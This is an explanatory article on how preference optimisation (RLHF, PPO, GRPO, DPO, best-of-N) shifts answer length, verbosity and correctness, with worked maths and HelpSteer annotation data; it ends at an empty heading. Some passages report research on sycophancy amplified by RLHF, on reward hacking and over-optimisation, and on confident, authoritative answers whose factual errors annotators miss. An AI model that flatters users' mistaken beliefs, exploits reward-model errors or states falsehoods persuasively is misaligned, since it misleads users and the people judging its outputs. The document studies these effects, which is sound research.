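# How preference optimisation changes the length, verbosity and other qualities of language-model answers

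## How preference optimisation works and which attributes are measured

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A judge reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training on many such judgments makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The judge can be a paid annotator, a user or another language model (an LLM judge). Developers use preference optimisation for qualities they can't write down as a rule, such as whether an answer is helpful or pleasant to read. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it alongside two other kinds of training that follow the initial training on raw text. These are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Lambert says preference training mostly shapes style, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

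A model might give two correct answers to the prompt "Is 91 a prime number?" One is "No, it is 7 × 13." The other restates the question, defines a prime number, tries division by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and arrives at the same factors. An annotator who marks the long answer as better might prefer worked explanations, definitions, a formal tone or simply longer answers. The annotator might also have found the two equally good and picked one at random. The training data record only which answer was chosen, so what the model learns from the label depends on the rest of the data and on the training method.

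### From example answers to a reward

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the sequence that later work followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of some 33,000 further prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

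To turn pairs into something a computer can maximise, researchers need a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that the probability of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

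where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two answers with equal rewards split the vote evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. A reward model is a network, often the SFT model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, which learns rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes nothing. As Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2*, an answer with a reward of 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer with a reward of 2 on another. The formula also assumes that each answer has a single score shared by all annotators. If half the annotators want brief answers and half want long ones, the model cannot represent the two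 groups and treats their disagreement as noise around a single average preference.

### The objective and the reference policy

The language model under training goes by the name of the policy, written $\pi$, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The standard objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

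The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers, and by itself it would push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest. The second term is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen model that is usually the SFT model that training started from. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. If an answer is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, its logarithm is about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 0.23 units of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if the answer adds more reward than that. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

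The penalty holds the policy back because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment and was trained on only certain kinds of answer. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token (the word or word-fragment that a model produces at each step) to limit over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising after the answers have stopped getting better. Their models still sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, a fault relevant to the opening example.

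The penalty depends on how much the probabilities of whole answers change, so it is the same for any two changes that move the policy equally far, whether they alter length, tone, truth or another attribute. The reference policy also limits which answers the trained policy can produce. In the exact solution to the objective, which the next section works through, an answer's probability under the reference policy appears as a factor, so an answer that the reference would never write keeps a probability of zero however high its reward.

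### Four ways to act on preferences

Ouyang and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It samples answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and raises the probability of tokens in answers that scored higher than a second network, the value function, predicted. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that the method clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. Clipping limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference policy. The KL penalty limits that total distance, though only weakly if β is low.

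Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does not use the value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt, 64 in that paper, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training therefore makes an answer more likely when its reward is above the group's average. *DeepSeekMath* kept a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, but recent training does not always include one. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to solve mathematical problems with tools, omits the penalty and takes its rewards from a rule-based verifier. This reinforcement learning uses no preference judgments, so its results provide little evidence about how human approval affects style.

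Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy implies a reward for every answer, equal to β times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. DPO fits this implicit reward to the preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss has no separate KL penalty, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the constraint enters implicitly through the reference model. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and never samples from the policy during training, whereas PPO and GRPO keep scoring the policy's latest answers, including any new tendencies that have developed during training.

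Best-of-N samples N answers from the policy, scores them with a reward model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N means stronger selection. The policy isn't trained further, so the method shows which answers the reward model scores highly without the side effects of a training run.

### Five attributes of an answer

To measure what preference training changes, researchers need to define the properties of an answer. The most detailed public definitions come from HelpSteer, a series of datasets from the chip company NVIDIA. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, argued that existing preference data did not specify what made one answer more helpful than another. Their annotators rated each answer on five attributes, from 0 to 4. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kept the five attributes, changed the scale to 1 to 5 and published much fuller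 instructions.

Helpfulness is an overall rating of how useful the answer is and how well it captures what the user wanted. In HelpSteer3, this rating explicitly takes the other four attributes into account.

Correctness means that the answer gets the facts right, invents nothing and covers everything the prompt asked for. HelpSteer3 renames the attribute "Correctness/Completeness" to reflect the last requirement. An accurate answer loses points if it leaves out a requested detail. This matters when studying length, because adding the missing detail raises both correctness and word count.

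A coherent answer is easy to follow, does not contradict itself and keeps to one style. Repetition counts against coherence, and in HelpSteer3 so does irrelevant material.

Complexity is how difficult an answer's language is, from words that a young child understands to the professional vocabulary of a lawyer or an engineer. Under the original guidelines, annotators judged it partly by who could have written the answer. In HelpSteer3, they judge only who could understand it, which is easier.

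Verbosity runs from direct and concise to wordy, long-winded or richly detailed, given what the prompt called for.

Higher correctness and coherence are always better, but the right level of complexity and verbosity depends on the prompt. A physicist and a ten-year-old who ask about gravity need different answers, and neither needs the most complex or verbose answer possible. The HelpSteer researchers came to treat the scales this way when training models with SteerLM, a method that teaches a model to write answers with requested attribute scores. In the first project, they requested the top score of 4 on all five attributes. For HelpSteer2, whose answers were about three times as long, Wang and colleagues got better results by requesting 2 on complexity and verbosity and 4 on the rest. To choose between answers, they used a weighted sum of the helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores,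 leaving out complexity and verbosity.

The HelpSteer3 instructions for ranking two answers tell annotators that verbosity and complexity should not normally affect their choice directly. Annotators should instead mark an answer down for coherence if it is padded, and for correctness if it is too short to include important information. When two answers seem tied, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one.

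For the number 91, "No, it is 7 × 13" seems to be the better answer under that rule, but under the same instructions annotators should also prefer answers that add clarity through relevant explanation. An annotator can therefore follow the guidelines and choose either the long answer or the short one, depending on whether they find the trial divisions illuminating or redundant.

### Length and verbosity

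Length is a count of words, characters or tokens that can be taken without reading the prompt, while verbosity is a judgment about the answer in relation to the prompt. The guidelines in HelpSteer, and later in HelpSteer3, explain the difference with a yes-or-no question. Answering "yes" is succinct, but answering "yes", restating the question as a statement and then giving reasons is verbose, even though the answer may be only two sentences long. The same two sentences would be very short as a reply to a request for an essay. Wang and colleagues state that one answer can be verbose and another succinct even when both are exactly the same length.

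A high verbosity score also does not measure quality. An answer can get the top rating whether its length comes from repetition or from insightful detail, so a rise in verbosity after training does not prove that answers got worse. Researchers look instead for length bias, a fault in which longer answers tend to score higher even when the extra text does not make them better.

Many experiments measure length and report it as verbosity, because characters are easy to count. Wang and colleagues did this themselves when they evaluated the models they had trained on HelpSteer, using the average number of characters in answers to MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part test questions. This is reasonable when every model answers the same questions, because the prompts then call for the same amount of text. It is unreliable for comparing answers to different sets of prompts, and a character count can never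 distinguish padding from substance.

### What one label merges

One of the worked examples that the HelpSteer annotators received illustrates the difficulty. The prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. The first answer just copies the passage's opening sentence, while the other two are proper summaries.

| Answer | Words | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
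|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 39 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 41 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Anyone would prefer the second answer to the first because it does the task. But it is also 24 words longer, more complex and more verbose, and the preference label doesn't show which of these differences led to the choice. When Wang and colleagues turned the HelpSteer2 ratings into pairs for DPO, they marked the answer with the higher helpfulness score as the winner and threw out ties, which left 7,221 training pairs. They did not use the other four scores to choose the winner. The second and third answers tie on helpfulness, so this method would exclude that pair.

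The Bradley–Terry formula predicts preferences from the difference between two answers' total scores, so reward models that weight attributes differently can make the same prediction. Suppose a reward model adds up weighted scores for correctness and verbosity alone, and the second answer beats the first by 3 points on correctness and 1 point on verbosity. A model that scores only correctness, with a weight of 1, computes a gap of 3. A model that scores only verbosity, with a weight of 3, computes the same gap. Both predict that the second answer wins 95% of the time, and adding more pairs with the same differences would not distinguish them.

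A pair of answers can separate the effect of correctness from that of length if it sets a short correct answer against a long wrong one, or contains two correct answers of different lengths, as in the example of the number 91. If such pairs are rare, or if annotators choose the longer answer in most of them, a reward model can fit the recorded preferences well and still score answers higher for being longer.

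## Why the same training moves attributes by different amounts

A reward model that scores longer answers higher will push the policy towards longer answers. How much longer they become depends on how varied the reference policy's answers already are as well as on the reward, because both appear in the exact solution to the training objective. A small bonus for length can therefore change the answers more than a large bonus for correctness.

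### The reference policy, reweighted

For a given prompt, the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a weight that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing by $Z$, the average weight, makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 1, an extra unit of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to other answers. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

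The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z$. Putting this expression for the reward into the objective turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

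### The change in an average is a covariance

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this solution to work out what happens to the average of an attribute. Let $g(x,y)$ be the attribute, for instance 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Its average under the trained policy is its average under the reference policy with every answer counted according to its weight. Subtracting the original average leaves

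$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}.$$

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the attribute tend to have larger weights. Shapira and colleagues' paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the theorem covers any bounded attribute. They use β for the inverse of the quantity above, so a larger value of their β means stronger optimisation.

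The same identity appears in the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) explains that a trait's average changes by its covariance with fitness, plus a second term for mutation.

For an attribute that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that have the attribute, $m_1$ is the average weight of those answers, and $m_0$ is the average weight of the rest. The factor $p(1-p)$, the attribute's variance, is 0.25 when half the answers have the attribute, 0.09 when 90% do, and about 0.01 when 99% do. An attribute that almost every answer already has can't become much more common, however much it raises the reward.

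When β is large compared with the differences in reward, the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change in the average of $g$ is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g, r)/\beta$. For a yes-or-no attribute, this approximation equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward between answers with and without it, divided by β.

### Half the reward, twice the movement

Suppose the reference policy's answers are correct 90% of the time and long 50% of the time, and that the two attributes are independent. The reward model gives 1.0 for being correct and 0.5 for being long, and β is 1. There are four kinds of answer, since each is either correct or incorrect and either long or short.

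| Answer | Share before | Reward | Weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 45% | 1.5 | 4.48 | 59.8% |
| Correct and short | 45% | 1.0 | 2.72 | 36.3% |
| Wrong and long | 5% | 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.4% |
| Wrong and short | 5% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.5% |

Correctness rises from 90% to 96.1%, and the share of long answers rises from 50% to 62.2%. The second increase is twice as large, although the reward for length is half the reward for correctness, because the reference policy's answers vary more in length than in correctness. The two changes add similar amounts of KL divergence, 0.026 for correctness and 0.030 for length.

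Measuring in percentage points makes the change in length look large compared with the change in errors. The error rate falls by only 6.1 points, from 10% to 3.9%, but a user might value that far more than the change in length.

Lowering β makes the contrast sharper.

| β | Correct | Long |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 62.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 73.1% |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 88.1% |

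As β falls from 1 to 0.25, correctness rises by less than 4 points while length rises by about 26. Shapira and colleagues prove that, as optimisation gets stronger, an attribute's average changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy. This accounts for the difference, because once 96% of answers are correct, few wrong ones remain to replace, but there are still plenty of short ones.

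This example assumes the reference policy is right 90% of the time on every prompt, but a real model's accuracy varies between prompts. If the policy is instead always right on 90% of prompts and always wrong on the other 10%, its average correctness is the same, but $p(1-p)$ is zero on every prompt, so the ideal solution leaves correctness at exactly 90%. If the policy is always right on 80% of prompts and right half the time on the rest, correctness rises to 94.6%. A model can usually give either a long or a short answer to the same question, but a fact it never learned may be missing from all its answers. When that happens, training can change the length of the answers but not their accuracy.

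The covariance is between answers to the same prompt, so a correlation across many prompts can mislead. Hard questions might draw long answers and low rewards, which would make length correlate with low reward even if the reward model preferred the longer answer to every question. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, separate the two kinds of correlation and point out that only the within-prompt correlation affects the policy.

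### Length can rise when only correctness earns reward

Now suppose the reward model gives 1.0 for correctness and nothing for length, but the reference policy's long answers are correct 95% of the time and its short ones 85%. Half the answers are long, so overall correctness is still 90%. With β at 1, every correct answer has a weight of 2.72 and every wrong one a weight of 1. The average weight is 2.63 for long answers and 2.46 for short ones, so the share of long answers rises from 50% to 51.7%.

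This side effect can raise the long share to at most 52.8%, the long share among the reference policy's correct answers, even if β is so low that wrong answers disappear. The mix of lengths among correct answers does not change, because they all have the same weight. If a trained model's correct answers to the same prompts have become longer, then under the ideal solution the reward must favour length or something correlated with it, such as detail.

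Correctness can also rise without being rewarded. If the reward model gave 0.5 for length and nothing for correctness, the share of long answers would rise to 62.2% as before, and the share of correct answers would rise from 90% to 91.2%. A small gain in accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Lamparth and colleagues work out a version for attributes measured on a continuous scale. If the attributes follow a joint normal distribution under the reference policy, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with weights $c_k$, then the average of attribute $j$ shifts by

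$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(\phi_j, \phi_k)\, c_k,$$

where $\phi_j$ and $\phi_k$ are attributes. An attribute with no weight of its own still moves if it correlates with one that has some. Its own weight matters in proportion to its variance. If answers have a standard deviation of 100 words, a reward of 0.002 per word with β at 1 adds 20 words to the average. With a standard deviation of 200 words, the same reward adds 80. Real reward models are not weighted sums, and Lamparth and colleagues offer this case as a proof of what can happen and not as a model of actual training.

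### Why comparisons do not pin down the reward

These examples assume the rewards are known, but a developer has only preference data. Suppose every pair compares a long correct answer with a short wrong one, and annotators choose the long correct one 82% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rewards of the two answers must differ by 1.5. Any division of the 1.5 between correctness and length fits the data equally well, but the resulting policies are very different. The three divisions below use the independent attributes of the first example and set β to 1.

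| Reward for correctness | Reward for length | Predicted choice of the long correct answer | Correct after training | Long after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 97.6% | 50.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 82% | 96.1% | 62.2% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 82% | 90.0% | 81.8% |

Only pairs in which one answer is longer and the other is more correct could separate the effect of length from that of correctness. An experiment is needed to find out whether annotators favour the longer or the more correct answer in such pairs.

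Even with well-chosen pairs, the size of the reward differences can be inferred only from the annotators' inconsistency. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved this for comparisons between sequences of actions, of which a single answer is a simple case. If annotators always chose the answer with the higher reward, their choices would show only the order of the rewards. If they make mistakes at the rates given by the Bradley–Terry formula, their choices also show how large the differences are.

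Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on unlimited data and on exactly that pattern of noise. A 73% majority for long answers gives a fitted gap of 1 whether every annotator was unsure or 73% firmly preferred long answers and 27% short ones. The formula also predicts choices that people may not make. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath's *Preference learning made easy* (2025), if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time.

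If annotators pick the correct answer in every pair, a larger gap between the reward model's scores for correct and incorrect answers always fits the data slightly better. The final size of the gap therefore depends on when training stops and on any limits the developer sets.

Shapira and colleagues show that winning most comparisons does not guarantee a higher average reward either. Suppose short answers all have a reward of 0, nine in ten long answers have a reward of 1, and the rest are rambling failures with a reward of −10. Long answers win about 66% of the comparisons, but their average reward is −0.1. Very weak optimisation would therefore make the policy write slightly fewer long answers.

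### Rescaling the reward

The optimal policy depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as the ranking. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every reward by a constant $c$ has the same effect as dividing β by $c$. Doubling the rewards in the first example to 2.0 and 1.0 takes correctness to 98.5% and length to 73.1%. A test that checks only whether a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly would give both versions the same score.

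A developer can also stretch some gaps between rewards and shrink others without changing the order in which answers rank. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes centring the rewards and then taking $\ln \sigma(r)$, the logarithm of the sigmoid from the Bradley–Terry formula. A rise from 0 to 1 adds 0.38 to the transformed reward, but a rise from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. Training therefore puts less weight on improving answers that already score well. According to the paper, this reduces reward hacking, where the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and the number of prompts whose answers do not improve.

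Best-of-N behaves differently because it uses only the order. Shapira and colleagues derive a covariance for it too:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big).$$

Here $U$ is an answer's reward quantile, the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. The formula is exact for best-of-N if no two sampled answers tie for the highest reward. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that these quantiles stay the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards.

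When the length bonus is small, picking the better of two answers has a much larger effect on length than the KL-penalised optimum does. In the first example, picking the better of two gives 99% correct and 70.5% long. Cutting the length bonus from 0.5 to 0.01 leaves both figures unchanged, because length still decides every comparison between two correct answers. With a bonus of 0.01 and β at 1, the KL-penalised optimum raises the long share by only a quarter of a percentage point.

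Practical reinforcement learning falls somewhere in between. Developers who use PPO often divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation to keep training stable, and Lamparth and colleagues note that this multiplies the effective β by that standard deviation. GRPO does something similar within each group of answers. If a model gives four correct answers to one prompt, two long ones with a reward of 1.01 and two short ones with a reward of 1.00, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the long answers +1 and the short ones −1. Two correct and two wrong answers with rewards of 1 and 0 get the same values. Once a model gets every answer to a prompt right, a tiny length bonus can therefore drive its updates as strongly as correctness did before.

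### How far the theory holds

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicts the direction of change. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers applied best-of-N to a different model's answers, sycophancy increased with N on those prompts and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence about the direction of change, but it doesn't test the size. The researchers also did not control for possible differences in length and tone between the two sets of answers, so the reward gap may not be due to agreement alone.

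Average rewards reliably predict which way an attribute will move only when optimisation is weak. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where a few answers with very high rewards reverse the direction. Suppose half the reference policy's answers are long, with a reward of 1. The other half are short, and 90% of them have a reward of 0 while 10% have a reward of 5. Long answers have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5, and under weak optimisation (β = 10) their share rises slightly, to 50.9%. Under stronger optimisation (β = 1), each of the rare short answers has a weight of 148 and the share of long answers falls to 14.7%, so a lightly trained model would be a misleading guide to the effect of further training.

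Lowering β can reverse which of two answers is more likely, and the change can look sudden. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) explains that the relative probability of two answers is their ratio under the reference policy times the exponential of their reward gap divided by β. Suppose one answer is a thousand times less likely than another under the reference policy but has 5 more units of reward. At β = 1 it is still less likely than the other, but at β = 0.5 it is 22 times as likely.

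The rare high-scoring answers may be excellent, or the reward model may have overrated them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that the outcome depends on how quickly errors in the reward become rarer as they get larger. If they become rarer fast enough, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving the optimal policy's answers. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are too common, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty, with answers no more useful than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured appeared to be of the safer kind, but warned that future sources of reward may not be.

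All this describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) estimates that policy without any training, by sampling 8,192 answers per prompt from the reference policy and reweighting them by their exponentiated rewards. But an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million tries has less than a 1% chance of appearing in such a sample. In actual training runs, Zhang and Ranganath found that the success of the optimisation was a better predictor of performance than choices that alter the objective's ideal solution. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the policies GRPO converges to do not follow the exponential formula, so for GRPO the percentages in these examples are at best a rough guide.

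The ideal solution also treats every answer separately, which a neural network can't do. An update that makes long answers more likely on one prompt changes parameters that the model uses for all prompts. It can therefore raise the probability of answers that the reference policy almost never gave, including ones longer than any the reward model has scored. Reweighting alone doesn't have this effect. PPO and GRPO score the new answers once the policy starts to produce them. Basic DPO never does, which may be one reason some DPO-trained models give excessively long answers.

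## What annotators reward when they choose or rate answers

Unlike the made-up rewards in the previous section's examples, real rewards come from people's judgments, so the size of any length bonus depends first on what annotators prefer. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 are useful evidence of these preferences because their annotators rated separate attributes as well as overall helpfulness.

### Ratings in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

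Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between each attribute and helpfulness, first for the original dataset and then for HelpSteer2. A correlation of 0 means two ratings have no linear relationship, and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion. The last two columns below, calculated from the published correlations and standard deviations, give the average rise in helpfulness for each extra point on the attribute.

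| Attribute | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness per point, HelpSteer | Helpfulness per point, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Correctness is by far the strongest predictor of helpfulness in both. In HelpSteer, the four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, but correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness), so the other three add about 0.3 percentage points. Coherence also correlates strongly with helpfulness, mostly because correct answers tend to be coherent.

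Verbosity mattered little in HelpSteer and hardly at all in HelpSteer2. The correlation between helpfulness and the number of characters in an answer fell too, from 0.20 to 0.08. Wang and colleagues take the lower figures to mean that verbosity and complexity had less influence on the HelpSteer2 annotators. They welcome this because a reward model can then learn that neither adds much to helpfulness. (A later section looks at the models trained on these ratings.)

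The table supports that reading for verbosity but not for complexity. A correlation depends on how much answers differ as well as how much annotators care, and HelpSteer2's answers differed less in complexity. Each extra point of complexity went with a slightly larger gain in helpfulness than before. The same goes for coherence. HelpSteer2's answers averaged 3.64 out of 4, so few were incoherent, but a one-point drop in coherence still went with a loss of almost a full point of helpfulness.

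### Why the figures changed

Several things changed between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. All the HelpSteer answers came from a single NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters. HelpSteer2 used models of several sizes from three generations, plus the open model Mixtral and some human writers, and the two answers to a prompt always came from different sources. The researchers also generated some answers by prompting a SteerLM model with randomly chosen attribute scores. If a random score makes a model write at length, the answer's verbosity depends less on how well the model understood the task, which would weaken the correlation even if annotators' tastes stayed the same.

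The tasks also differed. Many HelpSteer prompts contained a document to summarise or search, and the answers averaged 497 characters. HelpSteer2's prompts came mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and its answers averaged 1,493 characters. An extra sentence is more likely to add missing information to a 497-character answer than to one three times as long.

The rating process also changed. In HelpSteer, one annotator rated each answer without comparing it with the others. An annotator who gives high scores for everything will create a correlation between any two attributes, including helpfulness and verbosity. In HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rated each answer, so these habits partly cancel out, and each annotator rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other. Nobody has tested these changes separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

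Wang and colleagues also measured how well the HelpSteer2 annotators agreed with one another, using a weighted version of Cohen's kappa. This is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

| Attribute | First ratings | After improvements | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
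| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Unreliable ratings can't explain a correlation as low as 0.06. Annotators agree much less about verbosity than about helpfulness, which lowers the correlation, but the standard correction for this raises it only to about 0.09.

Agreement improved partly because the instructions were clearer and partly because data was discarded. The company that managed the annotators removed people who often disagreed with others and kept the three closest ratings out of up to five. The researchers then dropped the roughly 10% of samples where helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. About half of all annotations never reached the final dataset. This filtering makes the ratings more consistent, but it could also remove people with a real but unusual preference for long or short answers.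 Wang and colleagues filtered HelpSteer3 in a similar way, and agreement on its pairwise preferences is 0.89.

### Errors that annotators miss

In HelpSteer2, the same annotators scored answers for correctness and helpfulness, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.94. This shows that annotators found answers helpful when they thought them correct. The correlation could be this high even if they overlooked many mistakes, because a correctness score records only what an annotator believed about an answer.

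Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers check answers for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition, irrelevance and refusal of a reasonable request. A separate group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The 900 answers came from four models and a set of human-written references, and the prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

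The researchers then used lasso regression, which shrinks weak effects to zero, to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Six of the ten kinds had some effect, and refusal had the largest. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the material in the prompt had much smaller effects. The four kinds with no estimated effect were also the rarest, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people mind harmful content, for example.

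Factuality may have had a low weight because the people rating quality noticed the mistakes and did not care much, or because they did not notice them. The crowdworkers who labelled errors could also have missed mistakes. If many answers without an error label contain errors, the regression will underestimate how much errors matter. Agreement between crowdworkers was lowest for factuality (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and highest for refusal (0.94), which is easy to spot.

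The second experiment measured how much the annotators missed. Hosking and colleagues generated another 1,500 answers, some with an added instruction hidden from the annotators. The instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words as if talking to a child, or to use the technical language of an expert. As before, one group rated quality and another marked errors, while a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The figures below are the percentages of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

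| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported far too few errors in every condition. Among the first three conditions, they thought the authoritative answers were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the opposite. Inconsistencies with the prompt followed a similar pattern. In authoritative answers, crowdworkers reported a rate of 2.6%, while the researchers found 19.3%.

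The researchers' own figures are uncertain, partly because the samples are small. Three hundred answers over five conditions is about 60 each, so the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% comes from roughly 14 errors in one group and 6 in the other. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased, and they noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain, and it is good evidence that crowdworkers miss many confidently stated mistakes.

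### Assertive and complex answers

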